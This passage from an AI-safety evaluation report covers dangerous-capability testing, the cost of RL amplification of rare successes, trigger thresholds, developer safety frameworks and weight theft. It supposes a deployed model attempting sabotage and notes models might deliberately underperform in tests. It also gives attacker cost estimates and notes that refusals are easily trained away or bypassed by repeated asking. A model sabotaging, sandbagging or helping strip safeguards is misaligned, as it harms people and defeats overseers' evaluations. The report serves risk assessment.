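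The *Beam Model Technical Report*, however, treats success on its capture-the-flag challenges as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would be useful in a real attack. It notes that the challenges run in isolated environments and don't test whether a model can keep its access to a system or break into a well-defended one.

Written answers in biology are harder to check. For some of the gpt-oss tests, another language model graded the answers against a list of required points, which is quick but measures only what the model can write. Expert graders can judge whether a plan makes sense, but they are slow and expensive. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 67 specialists graded plans from 527 non-experts. The researchers warn that the cost of expert grading makes such studies hard to scale up. They suggest having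 AI systems score the plans first and experts check those scores, which would bring back some of the risk of grading errors.

Laboratory results are the most convincing evidence and the hardest to obtain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

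Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models available in the trial included o3, and the worst-case version of gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on written biology tests. Access to models that scored at that level did not noticeably help novices complete the tasks.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. The success rate for growing cells was 69% with AI and 55% without, although this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also got further through the tasks on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

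So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and more skilled users might do better.

The trial also suggests why written tests may overstate practical ability. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences or materials, and the researchers think novices may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show physical technique better than text can. Raising a model's score on written biology questions might not fix either problem.

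Results like these would also provide training rewards very slowly. The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory and completed the core tasks nine times, or about once every 2,500 hours. At that rate, collecting the 64 successes needed for one round of the expert iteration described earlier would take about 160,000 hours. Experienced staff would work much faster, and some steps are easier to check. For example, a machine counted the participants' cells, and an outside company returned DNA sequences within a day.

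| Verifier | Work needed for one verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Captured flag | A program compares two pieces of text | The simulated target has no active defenders |
| Language model grading a written answer | One or more further calls to a model | The grader can be wrong, and a good answer may not work in practice |
| Experts grading a written plan | Specialists' time for every plan | Experts judge only the plan, not whether anyone can carry it out |
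| Laboratory result | Days or weeks of physical work | Successes arrive too slowly for ordinary RL |

A trainer can therefore train a model on hacking tasks thousands of times with automatic feedback, but in biology would have to rely mostly on written tasks and hope that the improvement carries over to the laboratory. Rare successes are therefore easier to amplify in hacking than in biology in principle, even though the gpt-oss trial achieved the least in hacking.

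## What it costs to turn a rare success into a reliable one

Amplification has no single price because attempts and verifiers differ so much in cost. Whether it is cheap also depends on what it is compared with. A developer might compare its cost with that of training the original model, while a user might compare it with the cost of running the unchanged model until an attempt succeeds. An evaluator also has to ask whether the people who might misuse the model could afford to amplify it.

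### Share of the original training cost

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued that improving a finished model is usually cheap. They surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use and fine-tuning, and measured each by its "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means the improved model matches one trained with five times as much computing. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20.

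Davidson and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. In one technique, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, then trained on the solutions that passed an automatic check. This cost about 0.04% of the original training, which would be $20,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train, the estimate they cite for GPT-4. But they took their figures from other researchers' experiments and did not count labour.

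Results were more mixed in a 2024 test, in which evaluators ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks. OpenAI's own post-training (all training after the initial stage) had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, about as large a gain as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The evaluators then added better prompts, more tools and a second model to choose among possible actions, but the success rate rose only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. They could not retrain the model freely, so the test doesn't show what someone with the weights could have achieved.

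Developers have since devoted a much larger share of their training resources to post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of 2.8 million, or 0.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek then used 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total, to turn V3 into its R1 reasoning model. For a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports nine days of post-training in a 56-day project, or 16%. An outsider who retrains a recent model may therefore find, as in the gpt-oss trial, that the developer has already made the easy gains. The figure of less than 1% describes the techniques of 2023 and is a poor guide to how much compute the next improvement will take.

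### What recent RL runs cost

A single researcher can afford to run RL on a small model. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports runs of 60 to 72 hours on one machine with four GPUs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) puts the cost of training an agent to write research reports at about $1,700. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that made 12,800 attempts in 1,536 GPU-hours, or about 0.12 GPU-hours per attempt. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an April 2026 rental price of $2.49 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. At that price, each of the search agent's attempts would have cost about $0.30, including the weight updates.

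Training runs on large models cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a cost of $534,700 for three weeks of RL on 512 GPUs. The table uses each source's own price where there is one and $2.49 per GPU-hour otherwise.

| Source | Model trained | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 240–288 | $600–$700 |
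| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Research agent | 753 | $1,700 |
| *Glasseek* | Search agent, 9 billion parameters | 1,536 | $3,800 |
| *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| *Olmo 3* | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion parameters (extra RL only) | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, 660 billion parameters | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| *MiniMax-M1* | MiniMax-M1, 456 billion parameters | 258,000 | $535,000 |

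These prices mostly cover the runs that worked. DeepSeek first tried its method on a smaller model, and the Olmo team ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists only 763 GPU-hours for RL, but that figure leaves out discarded runs and the roughly 17,200 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning that came first. Preparing data can take even more computing time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic data for the Olmo 3 models took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on an older type of chip, compared with about 1.4 million for the whole 56-day project. Someone who copies a published method can skip some of this work, but still has to adapt the method to a new kind of task.

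### A worked example

None of these runs was designed to raise a 1% success rate on a dangerous task, so the cost of doing that can only be estimated. The trainer has to run the model's attempts, check them and update the weights. This also requires tasks for the model to practise on and people skilled enough to run the training.

Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time on each of 500 training tasks, which are similar enough that learning one helps with the others. Training goes through the tasks five times, and the model attempts each task 16 times per pass, for 40,000 attempts in total. In the first pass, the model would succeed about 80 times, and about 425 tasks would provide no learning signal because all 16 attempts would fail. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a run with the same total number of attempts, using 1,000 tasks, eight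 attempts per task and five passes.

The example makes four more assumptions:

- Updating the weights costs a quarter as much as running the attempts.
- An automatic verifier checks the results for free.
- Each task costs $100 to build, and skilled labour costs $100,000 in total.
- Training raises the success rate to 50%, on new tasks as well as the practised ones.

The last assumption is the most generous, since models with similar starting rates have ended up with very different results.

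| Cost of one attempt | Average cost of one success without training | Training attempts | Weight updates | Tasks and labour | Total cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $150,000 | $155,000 |
| $10 | $1,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $40 million | $10 million | $150,000 | $50 million |

When attempts cost $0.10 each, computing is 3% of the total cost. A skilled person who works unpaid and already has suitable tasks could do the training for $5,000. At $10 per attempt, the total is still within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker in the gpt-oss trial. At $1,000 per attempt, the total is about nine times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 from scratch.

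An attempt could cost $1,000 if it used 100 million tokens at $10 per million. Current open-weight models are much cheaper to run. At the UK AI Security Institute's estimated costs for a full-length run on a simulated network, 40,000 attempts would cost about $1.8 million with GLM-5.2 and $48,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The weaker model costs less per attempt but probably succeeds less often, and the number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the success rate. At a starting rate of 0.1%, the $10 run would need about 400,000 attempts and cost about $5 million.

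The example also depends on having training tasks close to the target. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.6 million attempts at mathematics problems. Its success rate on BoxNet, a puzzle task it had not practised, rose only from 3.8% to 9.9%. A Gemma model with similar training fell from 9.1% to 7.3% on BoxNet. Using ready-made tasks from another field to save money may therefore improve performance on the target task very little.

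### When checking costs more than trying

Free verification is realistic for capture-the-flag exercises but not for most written work. *TherapyGym* (2026) breaks down the cost of training a therapy chatbot on 17,920 simulated conversations. Of the roughly $700 total, $576 paid for another language model to judge the conversations, at about three cents each. If a specialist earning $100 an hour instead spent half an hour checking each attempt, checking 40,000 attempts would cost $2 million, compared with $4,000 to run them at $0.10 each.

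Slow results also limit how fast a model can learn, because the trainer has to wait for them before updating the weights. If each update in the example used attempts at 32 tasks, the run would need 78 updates. With a two-week laboratory test, the run would take three years, even if the laboratory could test every attempt in an update at once. Five rounds of self-training would take only ten weeks, but each round would require 8,000 experiments. Cheaper computing would not shorten the tests or reduce the number of experiments.

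### When training beats repeated sampling

A user who needs only one success should usually leave the model as it is. At $10 per attempt, the first success costs $1,000 on average without training, compared with $650,000 for the training run. Training pays only if the user needs many successes. At a 1% success rate, each success takes 100 attempts on average, and at 50% it takes two, so training saves 98 attempts per success. If a is the cost of one attempt, and p₀ and p₁ are the success rates before and after training, the number of successes at which training pays for itself is

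total cost of training / [a × (1/p₀ − 1/p₁)]

This comes to about 15,800 successes when attempts cost $0.10, 660 when they cost $10, and 510 when they cost $1,000. The first number is high because labour and tasks cost much more than the attempts. Without labour and tasks, the number would be 510 at any price per attempt, because the costs of training and sampling would rise in the same proportion. The starting rate has a limited effect because if success is ten times rarer, training needs about ten times as many attempts, and so does each success without training.

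A group that attacks thousands of companies could pass this point if the model's new skill works across targets. Many separate users of one trained model could also pass it, since only one of them has to pay for the training.

The calculation assumes that a failure loses only the money spent on the attempt and that the user can recognise a success. If either assumption is false, training can be worthwhile for a single use. The attacker in the earlier example has a 5% risk of being shut out after each failure. Raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% would raise this attacker's chance of ever succeeding from 17% to 95%, and spending more on further attempts against the same target could not make up the difference.

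### Predicting the return from a small run

Since nobody can be sure that training will work, a trainer would like to test it on a small scale before paying for the full run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how success rates grow with computing. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid):

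R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the success rate approaches, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

In their best method, B was about 2 and the ceiling was 61%. If a model started at 1% and followed the same curve, a trainer who stopped at a tenth of C_mid would see its success rate rise only to 1.6%. The rate would reach 13% at half of C_mid, 31% at C_mid and 49% at twice C_mid.

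Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. However, they usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including the earliest results made the fits less stable. The entire search-agent run in *Glasseek* lasted about 1,500 GPU-hours. Once a run is clearly improving, the method can therefore forecast how much further it will improve, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a success rate stuck near 1% will ever rise.

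The ceiling also depends on the trainer's skill. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A low plateau may therefore come from a fault in the training software that a more experienced team could fix. The model's strength matters too. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the fits were nearly indistinguishable, and then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the computing used. Both gave reliable forecasts for mathematics and for average scores, but not for programming and planning. The run on mathematics alone followed the simpler rule more closely, while the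 run that included programming levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicts.

A curve can also fit the data well without giving a reliable estimate of the ceiling. On one programming benchmark, the mathematics run raised the score from 29% to 35%. The best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, which means the data were not enough to estimate either.

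Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, doubt that any law holds for all RL tasks. They trained small networks to play two video games and could predict what an agent's Elo rating, which measures how often it outscores other agents, would be with up to 100 times more computing. They could not reliably predict its average game score. Someone planning an attack needs to know how often a model will succeed, but a rating shows only whether it is better than another model.

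In one of the games, a larger neural network led a smaller one at first, fell behind when both had three times as much computing, and then regained the lead. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents stopped fighting enemies as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. This is a form of ray interference, which also slowed learning on hard mathematics problems. The result suggests that progress could be less regular in a long attack on a computer network, where a model has to learn several different skills. It doesn't refute the curves for mathematics, because the agents were not language models.

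Halfway through a training budget, a trainer can reasonably use the results so far to decide whether to continue, at least on tasks as uniform as mathematics problems. None of the three studies supports predicting from a 1% success rate alone how much further training it would take to make an attack reliable.

### Falling prices

Any of these dollar figures could soon be out of date. *DEEPRUBRIC* puts the cost of an earlier, comparable research agent at more than $30,000, about 17 times its own $1,700. Most of the saving came from more informative grading, which reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 6.8. *MiniMax-M1* reports matching an earlier algorithm's results in half as many training steps. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that adding training steps alone brought diminishing gains for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that searching more systematically for solutions during training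 was more efficient. These savings came from better methods rather than cheaper hardware. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour in 2024, and one provider charged $2.49 for a similar chip in 2026.

Cheaper computing would reduce some parts of the estimate much more than others. If attempts and weight updates became ten times cheaper, the $50 million run would cost about $5 million and the $650,000 run would cost $200,000. The cheapest run would still cost about $150,000, nearly all of it for tasks and labour. It would still take 510 successes to justify the cost of computing, because repeated sampling would also become ten times cheaper. Cheaper computing would not shorten a two-week laboratory test.

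A single price is therefore less useful than separate estimates of the number of attempts, the tokens used in each, the time needed to check them and the hours of skilled work. An evaluator can use these estimates to recalculate the cost whenever prices change. A new training method is harder to account for because it can reduce the number of attempts needed.

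## Where to set evaluation thresholds

An evaluator usually has to decide how to treat a model before anyone knows whether further training would amplify its rare successes. One approach is to fix a trigger in advance, meaning a test result that leads to a particular action, such as further testing, tighter security or a delayed release. A dangerous model can pass if the trigger is too high, but the developer takes unnecessary precautions if it is too low.

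### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger could depend on the average success rate, on any success within k attempts, on the score after a fixed amount of further training, or on success at the separate steps of a task.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate above a set level | Models that already do well across many tasks | Rare successes, and reliable success at only a few tasks | Safeguards for a model that is good only at the easy tasks (luck rarely sets this trigger off) |
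| Any success in k attempts | Tasks where a trainer would have successes to build on | Success rates well below 1 in k, and models that have the skills but never finish | A check of each success, or needless safeguards if nobody checks |
| Score after a fixed amount of training | Rare successes that training makes reliable, and abilities that refusals hide | Gains that need more training, better practice tasks or a more skilled trainer | Safeguards for a skill that only the practice tasks supplied, on top of the cost of the training |
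| Success on component steps | Models that could finish if someone taught them to combine their skills | Models that reach the result by another route | Precautions against models that may never combine the steps |

A model that always completes one of 20 tasks and never completes the others has an average success rate of 5%, so a threshold set at an average of 20% would miss a completely reliable attack.

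Counting any success avoids this problem, but only if k is large enough for rare successes to appear. More attempts also make a false success more likely. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, an evaluation with 200 failed attempts has an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 18%.

A training trial comes closest to measuring what the evaluator wants to know, but only for one trainer with one budget. Chance also affects the result, since some of Bansal and colleagues' repeat runs from early checkpoints did not improve at all. If half of all runs succeed, an evaluator who does one run will miss the gain half the time, and one who does three will miss it one time in eight.

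A higher score after training may also reflect what the practice tasks taught rather than what the model could nearly do before. The evaluator can check this by giving the same training to an older model. If the older model reaches the same score, the new one adds little risk, although the older one may be more dangerous than the developer thought.

Tests of the component steps can overestimate or underestimate how well a model will do on the full task after training. In Qu's experiments, two models with near-perfect scores on the steps reached 48% and 0% after the same training, while another reached 40% despite failing one of the step tests.

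### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each of 20 hazardous tasks. The model succeeds once at each of two tasks and fails the other 198 attempts.

The average success rate is 1%, so a trigger set at 10% would not go off. A trigger that counts any success would go off for two of the 20 tasks, but that is too few if the developer acts only when the model succeeds at half of the tasks or more.

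At least three explanations fit this result about equally well. For each one, the table shows how often it would produce exactly one success on each of two tasks and none elsewhere, and how many successes to expect from another 100 attempts at each of those two tasks.

| Explanation | Chance of this pattern | Successes expected in 200 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a 1% success rate at every task | 26% | 2 |
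| The model has a 10% success rate at two tasks and never succeeds at the rest | 15% | 20 |
| The model never succeeds, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failures | 26% | 2, both false |

The cheapest next step is to read the two successful transcripts, which should show whether the successes are genuine. If they are, the 200 extra attempts, at $10 each or $2,000 in total, would show whether the model is fairly good at two tasks or occasionally succeeds at any task.

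Testing each step separately would distinguish between models that have the same overall success rate. Suppose each task has ten steps. A model that gets each step right 63% of the time will complete a task about 1% of the time. So will a model that gets nine steps right 95% of the time each and the tenth only 1.6% of the time. A trigger based on the weakest step might go off for the first model but not for the second. Yet a person who could do the hard step themselves would succeed about 63% of the time using the second model, without training it further.

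None of these tests shows how much training would improve the model. In the experiments described earlier, training that began at a success rate of about 1% had results ranging from almost no improvement to a 40% success rate. If the two successes are genuine, the best way to find out is therefore a training trial, in which the evaluator trains the model on similar tasks, keeps the original 20 out of the training set, and then repeats the original test.

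If training raised the average success rate to 20%, the repeated test would produce about 40 successes, clearly more than the original two. If training raised it only to 2%, the test would produce about four, too few to tell whether the model had improved. It makes sense to read two transcripts and spend $2,000 on more attempts before starting the 40,000-attempt run described earlier, which would cost $400,000 for the attempts, at $10 each, and another $100,000 for updating the weights.

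### Safety buffers in time, compute and score

A safety buffer is the gap between the score that triggers action and the level thought to be dangerous. It has to allow for improvements to the model between tests, and for other people getting more out of the model than the evaluator did. Developers can set its size in units of time, compute or score.

A developer who defines the buffer by time estimates how much a model could improve before the next test. Suppose a 50% success rate is dangerous and the odds of success double every two months. With a test every six months, the odds can grow eightfold between tests, so the trigger has to be at odds of 1 to 8, or a success rate of 11%. If the safeguards take another four months to build, the trigger has to be at odds of 1 to 32, or 3%. The two-month doubling time is an assumption, and a developer would have to estimate the actual figure from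 earlier models.

Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a dangerous model would still take six times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The 2024 version called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a sixfold buffer would leave a factor of 1.5 to spare.

A sixfold buffer is small compared with the improvements possible without a new large training run. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would each use up most of the buffer or exceed it.

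A buffer in score should cover the gain that further training could bring. The table treats a 50% success rate as dangerous and works backwards from it using three results described earlier, on the assumption that training would multiply the odds of success by the same factor as in each result.

| Earlier training result | Growth in the odds of success | Trigger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 4 billion parameters on AIME problems, from 10.0% to 19.3% | 2-fold | 32% |
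| Model with 1 billion parameters on word problems, from 2% to 18% | 11-fold | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on string problems, from 0.5% to 39.9% | 132-fold | 0.8% |

The highest of these triggers is about 40 times the lowest. An evaluator who chose the lowest would need about 400 consecutive failures on each task to be confident that the model's success rate was below it. Without a training trial on similar tasks, the evaluator has little basis for choosing a trigger.

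### What developers' frameworks require

Partly for this reason, Anthropic in 2024 dropped its sixfold buffer and a rule that evaluators should use 1% of compute for elicitation. For a model that cost $50 million to train, 1% would be $500,000, enough to pay for the computing in the training trial above. Evaluators instead had to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

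Anthropic had also not fully followed the old rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n, and that it had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

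Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July and listed as current on 2 December 2026, sets no fixed rule for fine-tuning, elicitation effort or buffers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic instead promises to publish a report every three to six months with its evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards and its reasoning about the remaining risk.

The policy also recommends industry-wide standards that Anthropic does not commit to meeting unilaterally. Under these standards, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. An argument about modified weights has to consider further training, but the policy lets the developer choose the test.

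Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) bases its buffer on time, using "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google can lower or raise these thresholds as models improve, and its rules for assessing risk don't give the buffer a numerical size. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses a model against a category of lesser risks that version 3.1 introduced.

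The framework says that Google's evaluators will seek to elicit capabilities using suitable software tools, computing power when the model is run, and "other augmentations". It does not specifically name fine-tuning. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, and says its evaluations therefore have to be conservative. It also checks for important new capabilities after each post-training run, which could catch an ability that its own training had accidentally amplified.

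The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is from April 2025. The company decided in August 2026 that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

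OpenAI applied the existing framework to its Astra model by announcing a possible danger before it was confident of it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High". After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

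According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level with "the right tools and access" can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A low score without those tools would therefore not show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss trial is the clearest precedent for testing a model after further training.

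Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, criticised AI companies' safety frameworks for leaving too much to the companies' judgement. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. The study came out in December 2025, before the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks.

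A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which covers how companies decide what level of risk is acceptable and turn it into thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

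The criticism of vague language is fair, but there is currently little evidence to support a precise buffer. A framework could still state the minimum number of attempts per task, the token limit and the training budget without claiming to know exactly how much a model might improve. Outsiders could then tell whether a result of no successes came from ten attempts or a thousand. The scores also measure only what companies have committed to in writing, so a company with a vague framework may test its models more thoroughly than it has promised to.

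### Hostile users and ordinary use

The right trigger also depends on which danger the developer wants to prevent. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a hostile person could achieve by prompting a model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously a model might behave when situations in deployment bring out behaviour that the tests did not.

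To estimate what hostile users could do with a model, the developer can have a team of testers play the attacker. The estimate is sound if the testers are at least as skilled as the real attackers and put in at least as much labour. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model.

Such an estimate can become outdated as training methods improve, and no single team can try everything the whole research community might. A developer that has kept its weights secure can repeat the tests with the new methods and add safeguards if the results show greater risk.

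Amplification matters most for this first purpose, because a hostile user may train the model specifically for the dangerous task. A training trial should therefore have at least the budget, practice tasks and skill of the expected attacker. The trial can be much smaller if that attacker is a criminal with $5,000 than if it is a group with a seven-figure budget.

Even without any amplification, a model with a low success rate can be dangerous in ordinary use because it may have many opportunities to cause harm. Suppose a company uses a model for 10,000 sensitive jobs, and the model attempts sabotage in every one with a 1% success rate. It would succeed about 100 times if nobody noticed the failures.

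However, if the company stopped using the model once a failure exposed it, the odds would be the same as for the attacker in the earlier example. With a 5% risk of exposure per failure, the model would have a 17% chance of succeeding at least once. To assess this danger, the evaluator needs to know the model's present success rate, how often it would try and how likely people are to notice a failure. The score after special training is less relevant. A model might also deliberately underperform, even in tests that involve training, so a low score in such a test does not prove that it lacks the ability.

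### How low to set the trigger

The case for a low trigger is that evaluations can easily underestimate a model. In *POPE*, Qu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems it had failed 128 times each, and its success rate on them rose to 13.6%. A trigger based on average success rate would have given no warning. Outsiders may also have more time or better tools than the evaluator, or use training methods developed after the test. If the harm is severe enough, a small chance of preventing it can justify many false alarms.

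The argument against a low trigger is that it can go off because of luck or a faulty verifier, and that once every new model sets it off, it no longer shows which ones are close to being reliable. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the most successful model in seven. A trigger that counted any success would have gone off for both.

Low thresholds can also divert effort from better tests. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards once its models could operate autonomously at a certain level, and it used the one-success-in-ten rule to test for this. By 2024, it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that led to more evaluation instead. It also tested models less often, because testing every three months had left its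 teams too little time to evaluate thoroughly and improve their methods.

The burden of a false alarm depends mostly on how the developer responds. Reading transcripts takes hours, but stronger safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models uses about 20% more computing, and that the company paused RL for about two weeks in August.

Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth it if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A $2,000 test that would reliably reveal the danger is worth running even if that chance is a few in a million. A single success in ten attempts is therefore a good reason to test further, but not always enough to require the safeguards. Developers can make this comparison only if they have decided how much risk they will accept, and Stelling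 and colleagues found the frameworks especially weak on this point.

A developer could therefore use two triggers. The first is any genuine success, after which the developer would run more attempts, test the steps and, if the results still suggest danger, run a training trial. The second is a high enough score after that trial, which would lead to stronger safeguards. If the possible harm is extreme or the trial would take months, the developer could add temporary safeguards while it waits for the result.

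The developer would still have to adjust the first trigger as models improve, either by using harder tasks or by requiring more successes. Google's framework allows this if further analysis shows that a model is still far from the dangerous level. But a company under commercial pressure could also raise a trigger only because it has become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They recommend recording each change and the reason for it. When a company moves a trigger, the record should include the follow-up results that led to the change.

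## What low success rates mean if model weights are stolen or leaked

While a developer controls a model, it can recover from setting a trigger too high by watching users more closely, strengthening refusals or withdrawing the model. None of these measures works against someone who has a copy of the weights. To decide how closely to guard a model with a low success rate, the developer has to consider who might obtain the weights and what they could train the model to do.

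### What changes when someone holds the weights

| | Through the developer's service | With a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Prices, rate limits and bans restrict them | Only hardware and time restrict them |
| Monitoring | The developer can inspect every attempt | Only the holder sees the attempts |
| Refusals | The developer can add filters and improve them | The filters are gone, and training can remove the refusals |
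| Further training | Unavailable, or a paid service that the developer can inspect | Any method that the holder can run |
| Withdrawal | The developer can ban the user or retire the model | Impossible |

An attacker who has the weights can keep trying without being banned, so a low success rate can be dangerous even without further training. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, and the developer would ban an attacker after ten attempts. Through the developer's service, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. With the weights, the attacker can make 300 attempts on a private copy of the target, which raises the chance to 95%.

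Refusals offer little protection. UK AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Its testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more requests.

Anyone who has the weights still needs hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which requires 13 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them at $2.49 an hour each would cost about $32 an hour, so $5,000 would last about six days. Training usually takes several times as much memory as running the model. A thief may also lack the software that the developer uses to run the model as an agent, and would then get a lower success rate than the evaluator measured.

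### Documented leaks and thefts

The best-known leak of weights happened in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the online forum 4chan. The Decoder reported at the time that LLaMA matched OpenAI's GPT-3, and sometimes outperformed it, despite being smaller. OpenAI could filter what people did with GPT-3 because they reached it only through the company's service, but Meta had no such control over the leaked copies of LLaMA.

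Also in 2023, an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder is not thought to have reached any training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public.

Thieves reached model weights in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first of two breaches affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. The weights were probably not the main target. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the attackers as a criminal group that wanted AI model credentials it could resell.

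None of these incidents involved the finished weights of a leading closed model, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. KQED, a California broadcaster, pointed out in July 2026 that no rule required AI developers to tell the public when they failed to contain their models. A developer whose weights were stolen might also keep the theft secret or not know about it.

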